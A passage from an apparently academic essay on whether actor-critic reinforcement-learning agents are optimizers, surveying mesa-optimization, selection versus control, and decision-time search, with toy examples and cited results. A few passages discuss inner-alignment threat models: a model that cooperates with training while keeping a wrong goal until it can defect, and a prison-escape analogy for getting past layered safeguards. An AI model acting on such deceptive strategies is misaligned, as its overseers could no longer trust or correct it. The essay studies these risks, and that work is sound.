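This account describes behavioural cloning well, but it fits an actor trained on a critic's gradient much less well, because such an actor has no solved examples to copy. Millidge acknowledges that reinforcement learning lacks ready-made solutions and must use proxies, but in his safety argument he still treats the agent as a model of a dataset.

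For example, suppose that in some state the stored actions are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learned critic is $Q(a) = 4a - a^2$. The three actions score 0, 1.75 and 3, and the critic's peak is at $a = 2$, outside the range of the data. Weighted behavioural cloning, a common way to learn from such data, copies the stored actions but gives more weight to those with higher scores. With weights proportional to $e^{Q}$, the action 1 gets about twenty times as much weight as the action 0.

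| Training method | Action it settles on | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|
| Copy all stored actions equally | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Copy them with weights $e^{Q}$ | 0.86 | 2.69 |
| Follow the critic's gradient | 2 | 4 |

Sharper weights would push the cloned action closer to 1 but never past it. The critic's slope at 1 is 2, so the gradient-trained actor moves past 1. Its action is better than any in the data if the critic is right, but if the critic is wrong about actions near 2, the data contain nothing there to correct it.

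With the critic held fixed, a larger actor and longer training tend to shrink the amortization gap. In the states used for training, the actor's output therefore approaches what a search over the same critic would return, or at least a local maximum. Millidge's contrast between the two kinds of optimizer in the limit of unlimited compute largely disappears in those states. A difference remains once the actor is frozen, because each forward pass uses the same amount of compute however difficult the case, and in an unfamiliar state the actor's output depends on how the network generalizes.

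In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) directly compared the two kinds of training in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. For each task, they first trained a value function and then derived policies from it in several ways, including weighted cloning and DDPG+BC, which follows the critic's gradient but includes a cloning term that discourages actions far from the data. DDPG+BC did at least as well as weighted cloning in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value-learning method. On a simulated walker whose data came from exploratory policies, with few good solutions to copy, DDPG+BC averaged 191 against weighted cloning's 99 with one value-learning method, and 193 against 94 with the other.

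Park and colleagues attribute part of the gap to which actions each policy can choose. A cloned policy stays within the convex hull of the dataset's actions (the region between them), whereas DDPG+BC can "hillclimb" the value function and extrapolate somewhat beyond it. On the walker, the cloned actions clustered near the centre of the range and the DDPG+BC actions were more spread out. Park and colleagues also found that strongly weighted cloning relies on a few highly rated examples and overfits to them, so overfitting also contributes to the gap. Still, the result fits the toy example, and it comes from a method that holds the actor near the data with a term that plain DDPG lacks.

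Some researchers choose weighted cloning because it keeps the policy inside the hull of the dataset's actions. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) uses it for this reason and to avoid querying the value function outside that hull. So how close an amortized agent stays to past behaviour depends on which loss the designer picks, although Millidge attributes this closeness to amortized agents in general.

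### Whether modelling a dataset is benign

In a comment on Millidge's essay, one reader also disputed the safety argument for agents that do learn from solved examples. The reader objected that "Everything can be phrased as distribution modelling", so modelling a distribution doesn't make an agent benign. A network that accurately copies a dangerous planner will be dangerous in the situations its data cover. The same reader suspected that poor generalization far from the training data, which Millidge had attributed to amortization, is really a limitation of current networks.

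Another reader replied that the restriction does exclude something, because Millidge uses it to rule out particular plans, such as the textbook from 2100. Millidge also argued only that compute improves safety if the data give little weight to unsafe behaviour, and a dataset of dangerous plans fails that condition. This reply is fair, but it means that someone has to ensure the condition holds.

In reinforcement learning that could be hard. A further comment pointed out that designers mostly spend extra compute on gathering more experience, so the dataset grows with the budget. With enough exploration, it would include the unwanted solutions that a search would have found, and the agent would learn to reproduce them. Removing them from the data might be as much work as steering a search away from them. The condition is even more demanding for a critic-trained actor, because the critic has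 to give low scores even to unsafe actions that are missing from the data.

One commenter also doubted Millidge's claim that behaviour far from the training data should be predictable. The commenter expected larger models to misgeneralize less. Researchers can measure how error on familiar data falls as networks grow, but the commenter saw no way to turn those measurements into precise forecasts for unfamiliar data, because nobody can list all the ways in which data might be unfamiliar.

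Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters in practice. A language model's developers can use a reward model, a network that scores answers, to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, which is amortized optimization. They can also generate many answers each time and keep the one that scores best, which is direct optimization. Pushing the score too high makes the answers worse, which is called over-optimization, and one commenter cited work which found that the damage follows different curves in the two cases. This supports a real difference between the two kinds of optimization, but it doesn't show that amortized optimization is safe. The commenter also noted that the training in that work used reinforcement learning instead of copying solutions, so it is closer to a critic-trained actor than to Millidge's definition of amortized optimization.

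### If search is not what matters

Hubinger and colleagues were ultimately worried about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. In a footnote, they say they assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective. They call this assumption reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. If it isn't necessary, an actor could fail to meet their definition, which requires search, and still behave in the way they meant the definition to catch.

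In *Malign generalization without internal search*, Barnett (2020) argued that a policy can fail in a way that looks just like pursuing a wrong goal, even if it compares no options and represents no objective. His example is a lunar lander that trains only on red landing pads and learns fixed rules for firing its thrusters according to where the red ground is. Sent somewhere with a blue pad and a red crater, it would steer competently into the crater. Abram Demski (2021) made a related point in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. Realistic strategies without search compress what they have learned instead of storing it in a lookup table, and a compressed strategy can generalize in the wrong direction.

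Barnett also thought that the definition excludes people. When someone makes a decision, he argued, they usually consider three or four alternatives at most, heuristics have already done most of the work, and it is doubtful that the brain contains an explicit objective function. This is awkward, because Hubinger and colleagues use humans, with evolution as the base optimizer, as a leading illustration of a mesa-optimizer. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Barnett and thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in this sense. (The two had discussed the matter just before Barnett wrote, so Shah didn't count his own agreement as independent evidence.)

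One of the definition's co-authors replied to Barnett that he was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that an agent's goals can differ from its reward. Mikulik had already written that he read "optimiser" as a metaphor for being goal-directed. This concession preserves the original worry, but it weakens the view that an actor is harmless because it doesn't search. If goal-directed behaviour is what matters, we can't tell whether an actor is goal-directed by counting the candidates it compares.

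Hubinger kept more of the original position. He accepted that simple agents could show something like Barnett's failure, but it still seemed to him that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would require optimization, though he was "pretty uncertain". An analogy from a commenter on Barnett's earlier post helps explain why someone might think this. Carol, a prisoner, never plans an escape but would walk out if she found a door open. If the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable, she stays inside with a probability of 99.999%. Alice thinks about escaping all day and will eventually arrange for all five layers to fail at once. Bob thinks about it for an hour a day, and for the guards he is far more like Alice than Carol.

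On this analogy, a frozen actor with no internal search is like Carol. The comparison is more reassuring for obstacles the actor never met in training than for those in its training environment. If getting past each obstacle raised the critic's scores, gradient descent could have improved the actor one obstacle at a time over millions of updates, and the finished actor would follow the whole route out without planning any of it.

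## The view that effective steering is optimization, with or without search

An actor can get past every obstacle and reach its destination without planning the route. Some researchers think this is enough to call the actor an optimizer, or at least to worry about it in the same way. They care about how reliably a system brings about a particular outcome, and they see internal search as only one way of doing that.

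### Selection and control

Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* (2019) in response to the structural definition, which requires an internal search and a represented objective. He started from Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Demski thought this covered two quite different situations.

A selection process can try any option, learn how good it is, and then try another. Earlier attempts don't affect how good later options are, and only the final choice counts. A control process follows a single path. Each action has real consequences and changes what the system can do next, and the full outcome becomes clear only when it is too late to change. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly several routes and keep the best one. It still hits a very small target, in the sense that nearly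 all the paths it could have flown would miss.

A controller also doesn't need to represent its target. Real thermostats store a target temperature, but Demski pointed out that a similar device could link many sensors to many corrections in such a complicated way that no single part stored the target. He described plants as very complex thermostats that achieve complicated goals in complicated environments with no apparent target inside them. Demski wasn't sure how real guided missiles work, but a missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target and probably calculates its course from formulas. If so, it has no goal in the structural sense, because it never compares alternatives.

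A chess program belongs to both categories. Every move in the real game counts, so playing the game is control, but the program chooses each move by searching through many possible ones. Demski agreed that a controller with a search inside is clearly agent-like, but he thought systems become agent-like somewhere before that stage.

Richard Ngo (2026), in *On Goal-Models*, gives the example of a rocket fixed on a target, which keeps checking whether it is on course and adjusts without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. On Ngo's account, a system can have a goal without such scores. This weakens one argument against calling an actor an optimizer, that the actor may keep only the location of the critic's peak and lose the scores around it. But Ngo still expects an agent to have some model of how it wants the world to be, and a purely reactive actor may not have one.

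### Where the actor fits

Training an actor is mostly selection, since gradient descent can pass through many poor versions of the network as long as the last one works. *Selection vs Control* gives a very similar example of the two processes combined, in which a physics simulator provides the gradients for training a network that then controls a real robot. The classification is less clear if the robot also trains in the real world, because each fall then has real stakes, and Demski counts a problem as control when every trial does.

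The trained actor is a controller, because at each time step it receives a state and outputs one action that partly determines the next state. Demski would judge a controller by what happens in the real environment, and a search by how well it finds options that score highly in its model. The amortization gap uses the standard for search, so it doesn't measure how well an actor steers. An actor that always outputs the critic's argmax has a gap of zero, but the robot it controls falls over if the critic overrates leaning forward. Another actor may have a large gap and still walk well, because the critic exaggerates the differences between several adequate actions.

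### A robot that recovers from a push

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system more precisely, as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. The definition applies to the whole physical system, including whatever is changing and whatever is changing it.

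Consider a simplified robot that leans $x$ degrees from upright. Without correction, the lean grows by a fifth at each step. The actor outputs a correction $a = -0.7x$, up to a limit of 4 degrees in either direction, so the next lean is

$$x_{\text{next}} = 1.2x + a.$$

| Lean after a push | Lean at the following steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4° | 2°, 1°, 0.5° | Recovers |
| 12° | 10.4°, 8.5°, 6.2°, 3.4°, 1.7° | Recovers |
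| 22° | 22.4°, 22.9°, 23.5° | Falls |

The target is the upright position, and the basin contains every lean of less than 20 degrees. Beyond that, the lean grows by more than 4 degrees per step, which is more than the actor can correct. The robot and the ground therefore form an optimizing system, although the actor only does one multiplication per step and compares nothing. For a walking robot, the target set would be the cycle of poses in its normal gait. If someone shoves the robot and it stumbles back into that cycle, it meets the same criterion, whatever happens inside its network.

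The actor alone would not count as an optimizing system. Flint lists a feed-forward network that identifies faces as an AI system but not an optimizing system, and a DDPG actor is usually a feed-forward network too. Unlike the face network's output, though, the actor's output changes its next input, through the motors and the ground. Flint also warns against asking which component does the optimizing. A person who is earning money needs a liver, but it makes little sense to ask whether the liver is optimizing for money. He accepts that a robot moving a vase divides fairly clearly into an engine and an object, but the actor is only one part of that engine, along with the sensors and motors. On his account, the question of whether the actor is an optimizer may therefore have no answer.

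Training forms a different optimizing system. In one of Flint's examples, a program finds the square root of two by gradient descent, and it still converges to the right answer if someone overwrites its estimate while it runs. Training likewise returns the one-weight actor to $\theta = 1.8$. If someone sets $\theta$ to 5 during training, the next two updates bring it to 3.4 and 2.6. If someone does this after training has stopped, the weight stays at 5. A robot with a frozen actor can therefore recover from a push to its body but not from damage to its weights. Flint similarly says that a self-driving car can cope if it is moved to another position on the road but not if its critical memory is corrupted.

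He also asks how easily a small change could redirect a system to a new target. Adding 1 to the simple actor's output makes the robot settle at a lean of 2 degrees instead of upright. With a deep network that walks to one doorway, nobody may know which weights to change to send it to another, and there may be no small change that does so. An agent that searches over a critic is easier to redirect, since replacing the critic is enough.

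### Why control could be as worrying as search

Demski later applied his distinction to inner alignment, the problem of making sure that a trained model pursues the objective its designers trained it on. A mesa-searcher is a trained model that uses an internal optimization algorithm, such as a planner, to achieve an objective. A mesa-controller is a trained model that steers effectively towards an objective by any means, including search, thermostat-like reactions or a memorized set of effective interventions.

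In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski argues that a mesa-searcher and a mesa-controller are equally concerning if they are equally effective, because their consequences are the same. If controllers without search turn out to be less dangerous, they are an easier case of the same problem, which is no reason to exclude them from its definition.

He also doubts that anyone can say where search ends. He describes a continuum from brute-force search, through methods such as Newton's that use a problem's structure, to calculus, decision trees and lookup tables. The critic $Q(s,a) = -(a - s^2)^2$ illustrates this. A brute-force search scores thousands of actions and keeps the best. Newton's method divides the critic's slope by its curvature to decide how far to move, and on this critic it reaches $a = s^2$ in one step from any starting action. With calculus, setting the slope to zero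 gives the same formula without a starting action. An actor could also learn the formula directly. All four give essentially the same action, and it's hard to see why safety should depend on whether Newton's single step counts as a search.

Simple parts that don't search might together approximate a search. In the discussion below *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* (2020), a commenter called Vaniver observed that well-tuned linear estimators can approximately solve many problems that calculus solves exactly, so a system that can't do calculus may still find a very good solution. Vaniver suggested that one might likewise build "a pretty good search-approximator out of elements that only do control". Vaniver gave no construction, but if the conjecture is right, the absence of a recognizable search is much less reassuring.

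Training may also favour control over search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that, with a fixed compute budget, search uses computation and memory that could have gone into running a better policy. This conclusion applies only to search, and the essay allows that gradient descent might still select for control, even hierarchical control. Whether trained actors learn to search is an empirical question, but if the argument is right, a definition of optimization that covers only searchers could miss the common case.

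A controller can pose more specific dangers if it keeps its knowledge of the goal separate from its knowledge of the world. A missile's guidance formula could do this, with the target's position as one input and the physics of flight built into the rest. In 2019 Demski thought that a controller without planning might be severely misaligned but would not explicitly plan a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it has an opportunity to do otherwise. But in 2021 he argued that a model without search could combine the two kinds of knowledge, and that training could then improve its knowledge of the world while leaving the wrong goal in place. Such a model might cooperate with training to serve its own goal. A small actor that maps joint angles to torques probably has no knowledge of its training process, so this worry applies mainly to much more capable systems.

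### Whether the definition is too broad

Ngo objected in the comments on *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that "mesa-controller" covers any highly competent policy. He suggested saying "competent policy" instead and adding, where relevant, that the policy searches or learns. Demski replied that a mesa-controller must not be totally myopic, because a system aimed only at answering each question well isn't steering the world anywhere, even if its answers are bad. He admitted he wasn't sure how to define "totally myopic".

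This reply excludes some competent networks, but probably not a DDPG actor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one in the critic's score, so training favours actions for their later effects. An actor trained with $\gamma = 0$ learns from immediate rewards alone. But if those rewards happen to favour standing upright at every step, it may recover from pushes just as well. An actor trained myopically may therefore still steer, which makes Demski's missing definition a real gap.

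Flint's definition is broader still. It counts a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley and a growing tree as optimizing systems, but not a bottle cap, which has no tendency to bring escaped water back. A critical review of *The ground of optimization* argued that this breadth makes the concept a poor guide to AI risk, because it also covers pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions. The review proposed that agency is optimization plus learning, so that an agent can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. By this standard, a frozen actor without memory is at best a weak agent. It can respond to differences it observes in the current state, but it can't learn from what happened a minute ago.

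Flint treats only some optimizing systems as agents, but the reviewer complained that he doesn't explain what distinguishes them from the rest. He also treats optimization as a matter of degree. A barrier in the valley would stop the ball, whereas a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. The system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance, so it optimizes more strongly. This seems a good answer for anyone who wants to compare systems, but the label "optimizing system" alone is little help in deciding which ones are dangerous.

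### Which alternatives count

Suppose a robot stands on an icy slope and slides to the bottom whatever its actor outputs. The robot and slope pass Flint's test, but the actor contributes nothing to the outcome. An actor's contribution has to be measured against what would have happened otherwise, and the result depends on the alternative chosen. If random motor commands would keep a pushed robot standing in one run out of a million, an actor that keeps it standing achieves about 20 bits of optimization. The figure is only 1 bit if the comparison is with a hand-written balancing rule that works half the time. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski calls the assessment of a controller "very subjective" because someone has to choose the counterfactuals and the baseline, and may have to infer the objective as well.

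Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a similar objection to a formal measure by MacDermott and colleagues. That measure rates how goal-directed a system is towards an objective by how well one can predict its decisions by assuming it is optimizing that objective. A mouse that always takes the single best route to some cheese gets the highest rating, and a mouse that wanders at random gets the lowest. Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. Random and optimal behaviour are then the same, and whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how the researcher models its choices.

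Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the same behaviour fits many goals, some more specific than others. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Likewise, a robot's recovery from a push fits the goals of staying upright, keeping its head above a certain height and moving forward. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system.

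For simulated robots, part of this problem can be solved in practice. A researcher can run the counterfactuals by resetting the simulator, pushing the robot a thousand times from different directions, and then repeating the test with random commands or with the motors off. Someone still has to choose the pushes and the baseline, but a claim such as "this actor recovers from 95% of pushes below a stated force, and random commands almost never do" is objective.

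Rajcic and Søgaard argue that it is also hard to distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin, by looking for goals in a model's activations. Behavioural tests at least don't require agreement on what a search looks like.

### What steering predicts about new states

The most serious objection is that successful steering may be weak evidence of how an agent will behave in unfamiliar conditions. In one experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order while an expert partner did the same. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always used a wrong order. The agent followed it competently and kept collecting negative rewards. During training, following the partner had meant visiting the spheres in the right order. In another test,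 the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. An observer who had seen only the training behaviour would have had no reason to expect the unintended target in the first test or the breakdown of steering in the second.

Evan Hubinger, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), preferred a mechanistic definition of an optimizer to Flint's, partly because training selects between internal mechanisms. Researchers can therefore ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer in the mechanistic sense. A definition based on outward behaviour gives them less basis for estimating this.

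Raymond Douglas (2026), in *Optimisation*, sharpens the objection. He separates systems whose behaviour follows from predictions about how to reach an outcome from systems whose behaviour some process selected because it reached the outcome. He puts gradient descent on Atari games in the second group, and an actor trained on a critic seems to belong there too. Selected behaviour, he argues, need not involve any intention and generalizes "pretty poorly" outside the conditions that produced it. However, he also warns that people who overlook selection underestimate how much computation has gone into finding a solution. A single pass through an actor is cheap, but its weights reflect millions of updates. So his essay supports the claim that an actor without search can be highly optimized, while giving a reason to doubt that it will keep steering well in new conditions. (One commenter disputed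 whether gradient descent is a selective process at all, since it has no population of competing candidates. Another replied that it can be seen as choosing between small local steps.)

Ngo thinks the picture of constant steering makes most sense when an agent is already close to its goal. A chief executive can keep a company on a steady course, but a student who hopes to run one first has to choose between plans. A robot regaining its balance is very close to its target, so its success is weak evidence that steering without search could reach distant targets. A commenter on *On Goal-Models* objected that choosing a career is still control in Demski's sense, because the student can have only one career. That seems to be a correct use of "control", but the student still has to compare plans in advance.

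Defenders of the behavioural view can answer that finding a search would not settle the matter either. In the maze with red exit doors, knowing that the agent searches doesn't reveal whether it is searching for doors or red things. And Flint's definition requires success only within a limited basin of attraction.

These replies are reasonable, but Demski's claim that equally effective systems are equally concerning still has a problem. Two systems may be equally effective on every test so far and then differ in a new situation, where one can work out a new route to its target and the other can only react. Demski acknowledges a version of this in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. If a model without an explicitly represented objective fails in one new situation, there is little reason to expect it to fail in the same direction in the next. An actor that failed in the same direction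 across many unrelated situations would therefore be more worrying than one with scattered failures, because the pattern would suggest that it had compressed its behaviour around a wrong objective.

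## The view that it depends on what runs when the agent acts

On a third view, an agent is an optimizer to the degree that it optimizes against its critic when it acts. To work out a new route to its target, an agent needs some way to compare or improve actions when the new situation arises. Two agents with identical actors and critics can differ in this ability, because one runs only its actor when it acts and the other also uses its critic.

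### From no critic to a full search

A frozen single-pass actor does not use the critic when it acts. In best-of-N selection, the actor proposes N actions and the agent takes the one the critic scores highest. In gradient refinement, the agent starts from an action and moves it along the critic's gradient for one or more steps. A full search, such as QT-Opt's cross-entropy method, looks for the critic's maximum without using an actor.

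The one-weight actor $a = 1.8s$ illustrates the differences in state 3, where the critic $-(a - s^2)^2$ peaks at $a = 9$. Here best-of-N also tries the actions 1 above and 1 below the actor's output, and gradient refinement takes five steps of size 0.1. The last two columns give the results in state 1 after someone replaces the critic with $-(a+s)^2$, which peaks at $a = -1$.

| What runs at decision time | Action in state 3 | Amortization gap | Action in state 1, new critic | Amortization gap |
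|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor only | 5.4 | 12.96 | 1.8 | 7.84 |
| Best of three proposals | 6.4 | 6.76 | 0.8 | 3.24 |
| Five gradient steps | 7.82 | 1.39 | −0.08 | 0.84 |
| Full search | 9 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The order of the two middle rows depends on the settings. More widely spread proposals could beat five short steps, and a critic with several peaks could trap the gradient steps on a low one. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on simulated manipulation tasks, using the same critic for both. The actor only imitates the dataset. It turns random noise into an action over several steps, and the paper's method, QGF, adds the critic's slope at each step. QGF did better than best-of-4 and slightly worse than best-of-16. Best-of-N needed orders of magnitude more computation, so the ordering doesn't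 follow the amount of computation.

Many systems combine these designs. *Policy Agnostic RL* (2024) samples several actions, keeps the few that the critic scores highest, and then refines those by gradient. In the agent described in *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (2024), amortization makes a very small search work. The agent can use only two candidates per decision, one drawn at random and one from a network that predicts the argmax. Replacing the network's candidate with a second random one made performance significantly worse, particularly with more action dimensions.

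Full searches also differ from one another. QT-Opt compares single movements and relies on the critic for everything after that, whereas a planner such as MuZero uses a learned model of its environment to look several moves ahead. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this decision-time planning with background planning, which uses the model to improve the agent's policy ahead of time. They found that classical decision-time planning did worse than background planning, but that modern versions could do as well or better.

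### Where search begins

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities using an explicit objective. Best-of-N selection meets this definition if the actor and critic together count as the system. With N = 1 the agent is a single-pass actor and compares nothing, but N = 2 is enough because the agent then compares two candidates using an explicit score.

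This threshold is very low. Picking the better of two random candidates amounts to 1 bit of selection, and picking the best of 32 amounts to 5 bits. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), average success on four robot tasks peaked at 32 candidates, but the gains over 8 or 16 were marginal, and each decision took 3.49 times as long as with one candidate. The structural definition puts all of these agents in the same class as a chess program that examines millions of positions, so it is useful to measure how much selection an agent does as well as classify it.

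Even a small search can make a large difference. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained an actor only to imitate a fixed dataset, froze it, and used a separately trained critic to choose among its proposals. Across 30 goal-reaching tasks, average success with one type of critic was 68.49%, compared with 47.89% for the original method, in which the critic guides the actor's training.

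Gradient refinement needs a slightly different argument because it improves one candidate action instead of comparing several. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer, and they cite Universal Planning Networks as a learned system that performs optimization, since these networks plan by running gradient descent internally. Several steps of refinement should therefore count as optimization. A single step is harder to classify, since the agent moves the action once and never checks whether its score went up.

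Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RetraQ*, used exactly one step in their experiments. Their method also filters the critic's slope and corrects the resulting action, to keep it close to actions like those in the data. On a real robot that had learned to insert a plug by imitation, this raised success from 55.0% to 76.7% without changing the robot's policy weights. The refined action can also serve as a training target, so that the actor learns to output it without help. With online training of this kind, success reached 98.3% within 30 minutes and 100% within an hour. (This doesn't show that training beats refinement, because the robot was also collecting new data and updating its critic.)

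The same calculation is part of a decision if the robot executes the result and part of training if the actor learns to reproduce it, so it is hard to treat the two cases as different in kind. But once the actor has learned the result and the critic is gone, the agent can't repeat the calculation in a situation that training didn't cover.

### Optimizers that engineers build in

Even if a best-of-N agent counts as an optimizer, it isn't a mesa-optimizer in the original sense, because engineers wrote the search and training supplied only the proposals and the scores. Hubinger and colleagues describe TreeQN, an agent with a tree search built into its network, as "an optimizer by design", and they say much the same about the hard-coded tree search in the best programs for Go and chess.

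One of their two safety concerns, that a system might perform optimization its programmers never intended, doesn't apply to a search that the programmers wrote. Their other concern, that the search might optimize for the wrong objective, still applies because the critic is learned. But it is easier to investigate here, because engineers know which network contains the objective and can use that network to score any action, or replace it.

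Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that building in a search could reduce the benefit of learning one. In their toy model, training has $P$ bits of optimization to spend on $k$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. A learned search that contributes $x$ bits whenever it runs costs $f(x)$ bits to find, so the total for each situation is

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{k} + x.$$

Suppose that $P = 1000$ and that finding a search worth 20 bits uses 100 of it. With two kinds of situation, the total is 470 with the search and 500 without it. With ten, it is 110 with the search and 100 without. Search at decision time therefore helps when situations are varied. If engineers supply the search, that 100 can go to everything else in training. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable simplifications, but it shows why optimization in training and at decision time can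 partly substitute for each other.

### Learning to refine an action

Iterative amortization is harder to classify, because engineers write the loop but training determines what happens inside it. Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, built such an agent on top of SAC. As in SAC, the agent samples its action from a Gaussian. Write $\lambda$ for the Gaussian's means and standard deviations, and $J$ for SAC's objective, which adds an entropy bonus to the critic's average score. An ordinary SAC actor computes $\lambda$ from the state alone. The new network $f_\phi$ also receives the current $\lambda$ and the slope of $J$, and it runs repeatedly:

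$$\lambda \leftarrow f_\phi(s, \lambda, \nabla_\lambda J).$$

At each time step the agent proceeds as follows.

1. It sets every mean to 0 and every standard deviation to 1.
2. It uses the critic to compute the slope of $J$ at the current $\lambda$.
3. The network outputs a proposed value $\delta$ and a gate $\omega$ between 0 and 1 for each number in $\lambda$, and the agent replaces $\lambda$ with $\omega\lambda + (1 - \omega)\delta$.
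4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has made five updates, and then samples an action.

If a mean is 0.2, the proposal is 0.8 and the gate is 0.75, the new mean is $0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.35$. Training adjusts $\phi$ to raise $J$, so the network learns how far to move for a given slope. This makes it more efficient than general-purpose methods such as Adam (a standard form of gradient descent) and the cross-entropy method, which both needed more than ten times as many iterations to reach similar values of $J$.

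The complete agent, with its critic, clearly optimizes when it acts, but whether it is a mesa-optimizer is less clear. Hubinger and colleagues were interested in optimization that emerges because it helps with some other task. They set aside learned optimizers trained on the task of optimization itself, and $f_\phi$ seems to be one of these.

Marino and colleagues compared the iterative agent with ordinary SAC on eight simulated movement tasks, ranging from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid, with five random seeds for each. It matched or outperformed SAC on all eight. On two simpler pendulum tasks, the methods performed about equally well. For most of the tasks, they tried two critic architectures and reported each method's results with the better one, so the two agents sometimes had different kinds of critic.

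### Small gaps that matter during training

The obvious explanation is that refinement brings the agent closer to its critic's maximum. To check this, Marino and colleagues measured how much 100 further gradient steps would raise $J$ at 100 states that each agent visited. The increase was smaller on average for the iterative agents. The comparison is rough, since each agent had its own critic, and the increases were small relative to $J$ for both methods.

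They then tested whether closing the gap with more optimization at decision time helps a trained agent, and on these tasks it didn't. Giving single-pass actors 50 extra gradient steps before each action didn't noticeably change their returns. Giving the iterative agents five more refinement steps brought $J$ closer to its maximum, but returns stayed about the same, except on two tasks, a running "cheetah" and a two-legged walker, where they fell slightly.

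More refinement steps did generally give better returns when Marino and colleagues trained agents with one, two or five of them. An agent that finds high-scoring actions during training will try them, and the rewards then confirm or correct the critic's scores. The scores get no such correction when steps are added after training.

Refinement also changes which actions the agent explores. Because it is partly random, it can end at different peaks of the critic on different runs in the same state, whereas an ordinary SAC actor always outputs the same Gaussian for that state. To test how much this mattered, the researchers gave the single-pass actor a distribution that can have several peaks. The actor then caught up on the hopper and the walker but not on the cheetah. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from exploring several good actions, and some of the rest from more accurate optimization.

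### Better optimizers can overestimate more

With SAC's usual settings, the iterative agent's critic overestimated values more than the single-pass agent's did, and its policy changed more rapidly. A better optimizer is also better at finding actions whose scores are too high, and Marino and colleagues warn that the problem applies to any improved optimizer. Their remedy was to make the training targets more pessimistic. With two critics whose scores have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the target uses

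$$\hat{Q} = m - \beta\sigma.$$

If the critics score an action at 4 and 6, then $m = 5$ and $\sigma = 1$. The usual setting, $\beta = 1$, gives 4, the lower score. Marino and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 2.5 on most tasks, which would lower the estimate in this example to 2.5, below both critics' scores. The higher $\beta$ reduced overestimation and made training more stable. They used 1.5 on the hopper, where 2.5 was too pessimistic and hurt performance. While collecting data, they kept $\beta = 1$ to avoid discouraging exploration.

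The single-pass agent also kept $\beta = 1$, because higher values didn't help it. The results on the eight tasks therefore compare ordinary SAC to a combination of refinement and a larger penalty, so they don't show that refinement alone would have done as well.

An agent can also rank higher on the scale of decision-time optimization but do worse at its task simply because it uses the critic to choose among more candidate actions. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (2026) tested this on a small problem where every action's true value is known. With critics trained by contrastive learning (which teaches a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones), more candidates raised the chosen action's score but lowered its true value. With a critic trained on Bellman targets, the agent continued to pick actions close to the best candidate.

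### New critics and new goals

Marino and colleagues also argued that a single-pass actor can't generalize to new objectives, because it receives the objective's slope only in training, after it has produced an output. An iterative optimizer receives the slope while it is still choosing an output, so it can adjust when the objective changes.

They tested this on the cheetah task. They took the refinement network from an agent without a model of its environment and gave it new value estimates, which combined the critics with short predictions from a learned model. The network had never trained on these estimates, yet it immediately performed as well as the agent that had trained on them. This is good evidence that the network had learned something general about optimizing. However, the experiment covered only one task, and both sets of estimates predicted the return from the same rewards.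 It therefore shows transfer to a new estimate of the same goal, and transfer to a different goal might be harder.

The claim about single-pass actors also has an important exception, because an actor can take a description of the goal as an extra input. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) uses DDPG with an actor $\mu(s, g)$ and a critic $Q(s, a, g)$ that both receive the goal $g$, and each goal has its own reward function. It also relabels past attempts. If a robot tries to push a block to one spot and the block ends up at another, the algorithm can store the attempt as a success at reaching the second spot, so varied outcomes provide practice at many goals.

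In the toy example, let the critic be $-(a - gs)^2$ and suppose training produces the actor $a = gs$. When $s = 1$, changing $g$ from 2 to −1 immediately changes the action from 2 to −1, even though the actor is frozen and does no search.

Some actors accept a much wider range of goals. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes forward-backward representations, in which a network $B$ converts each state into a list of numbers. Given a new reward function $r$, the agent samples some states and computes the average

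$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_s[B(s)\,r(s)],$$

which it then passes to an actor as the description of the task. In theory this works for any bounded reward function. Computing an average is not a search over actions, so a frozen actor can respond to a reward function that nobody had specified when it was trained.

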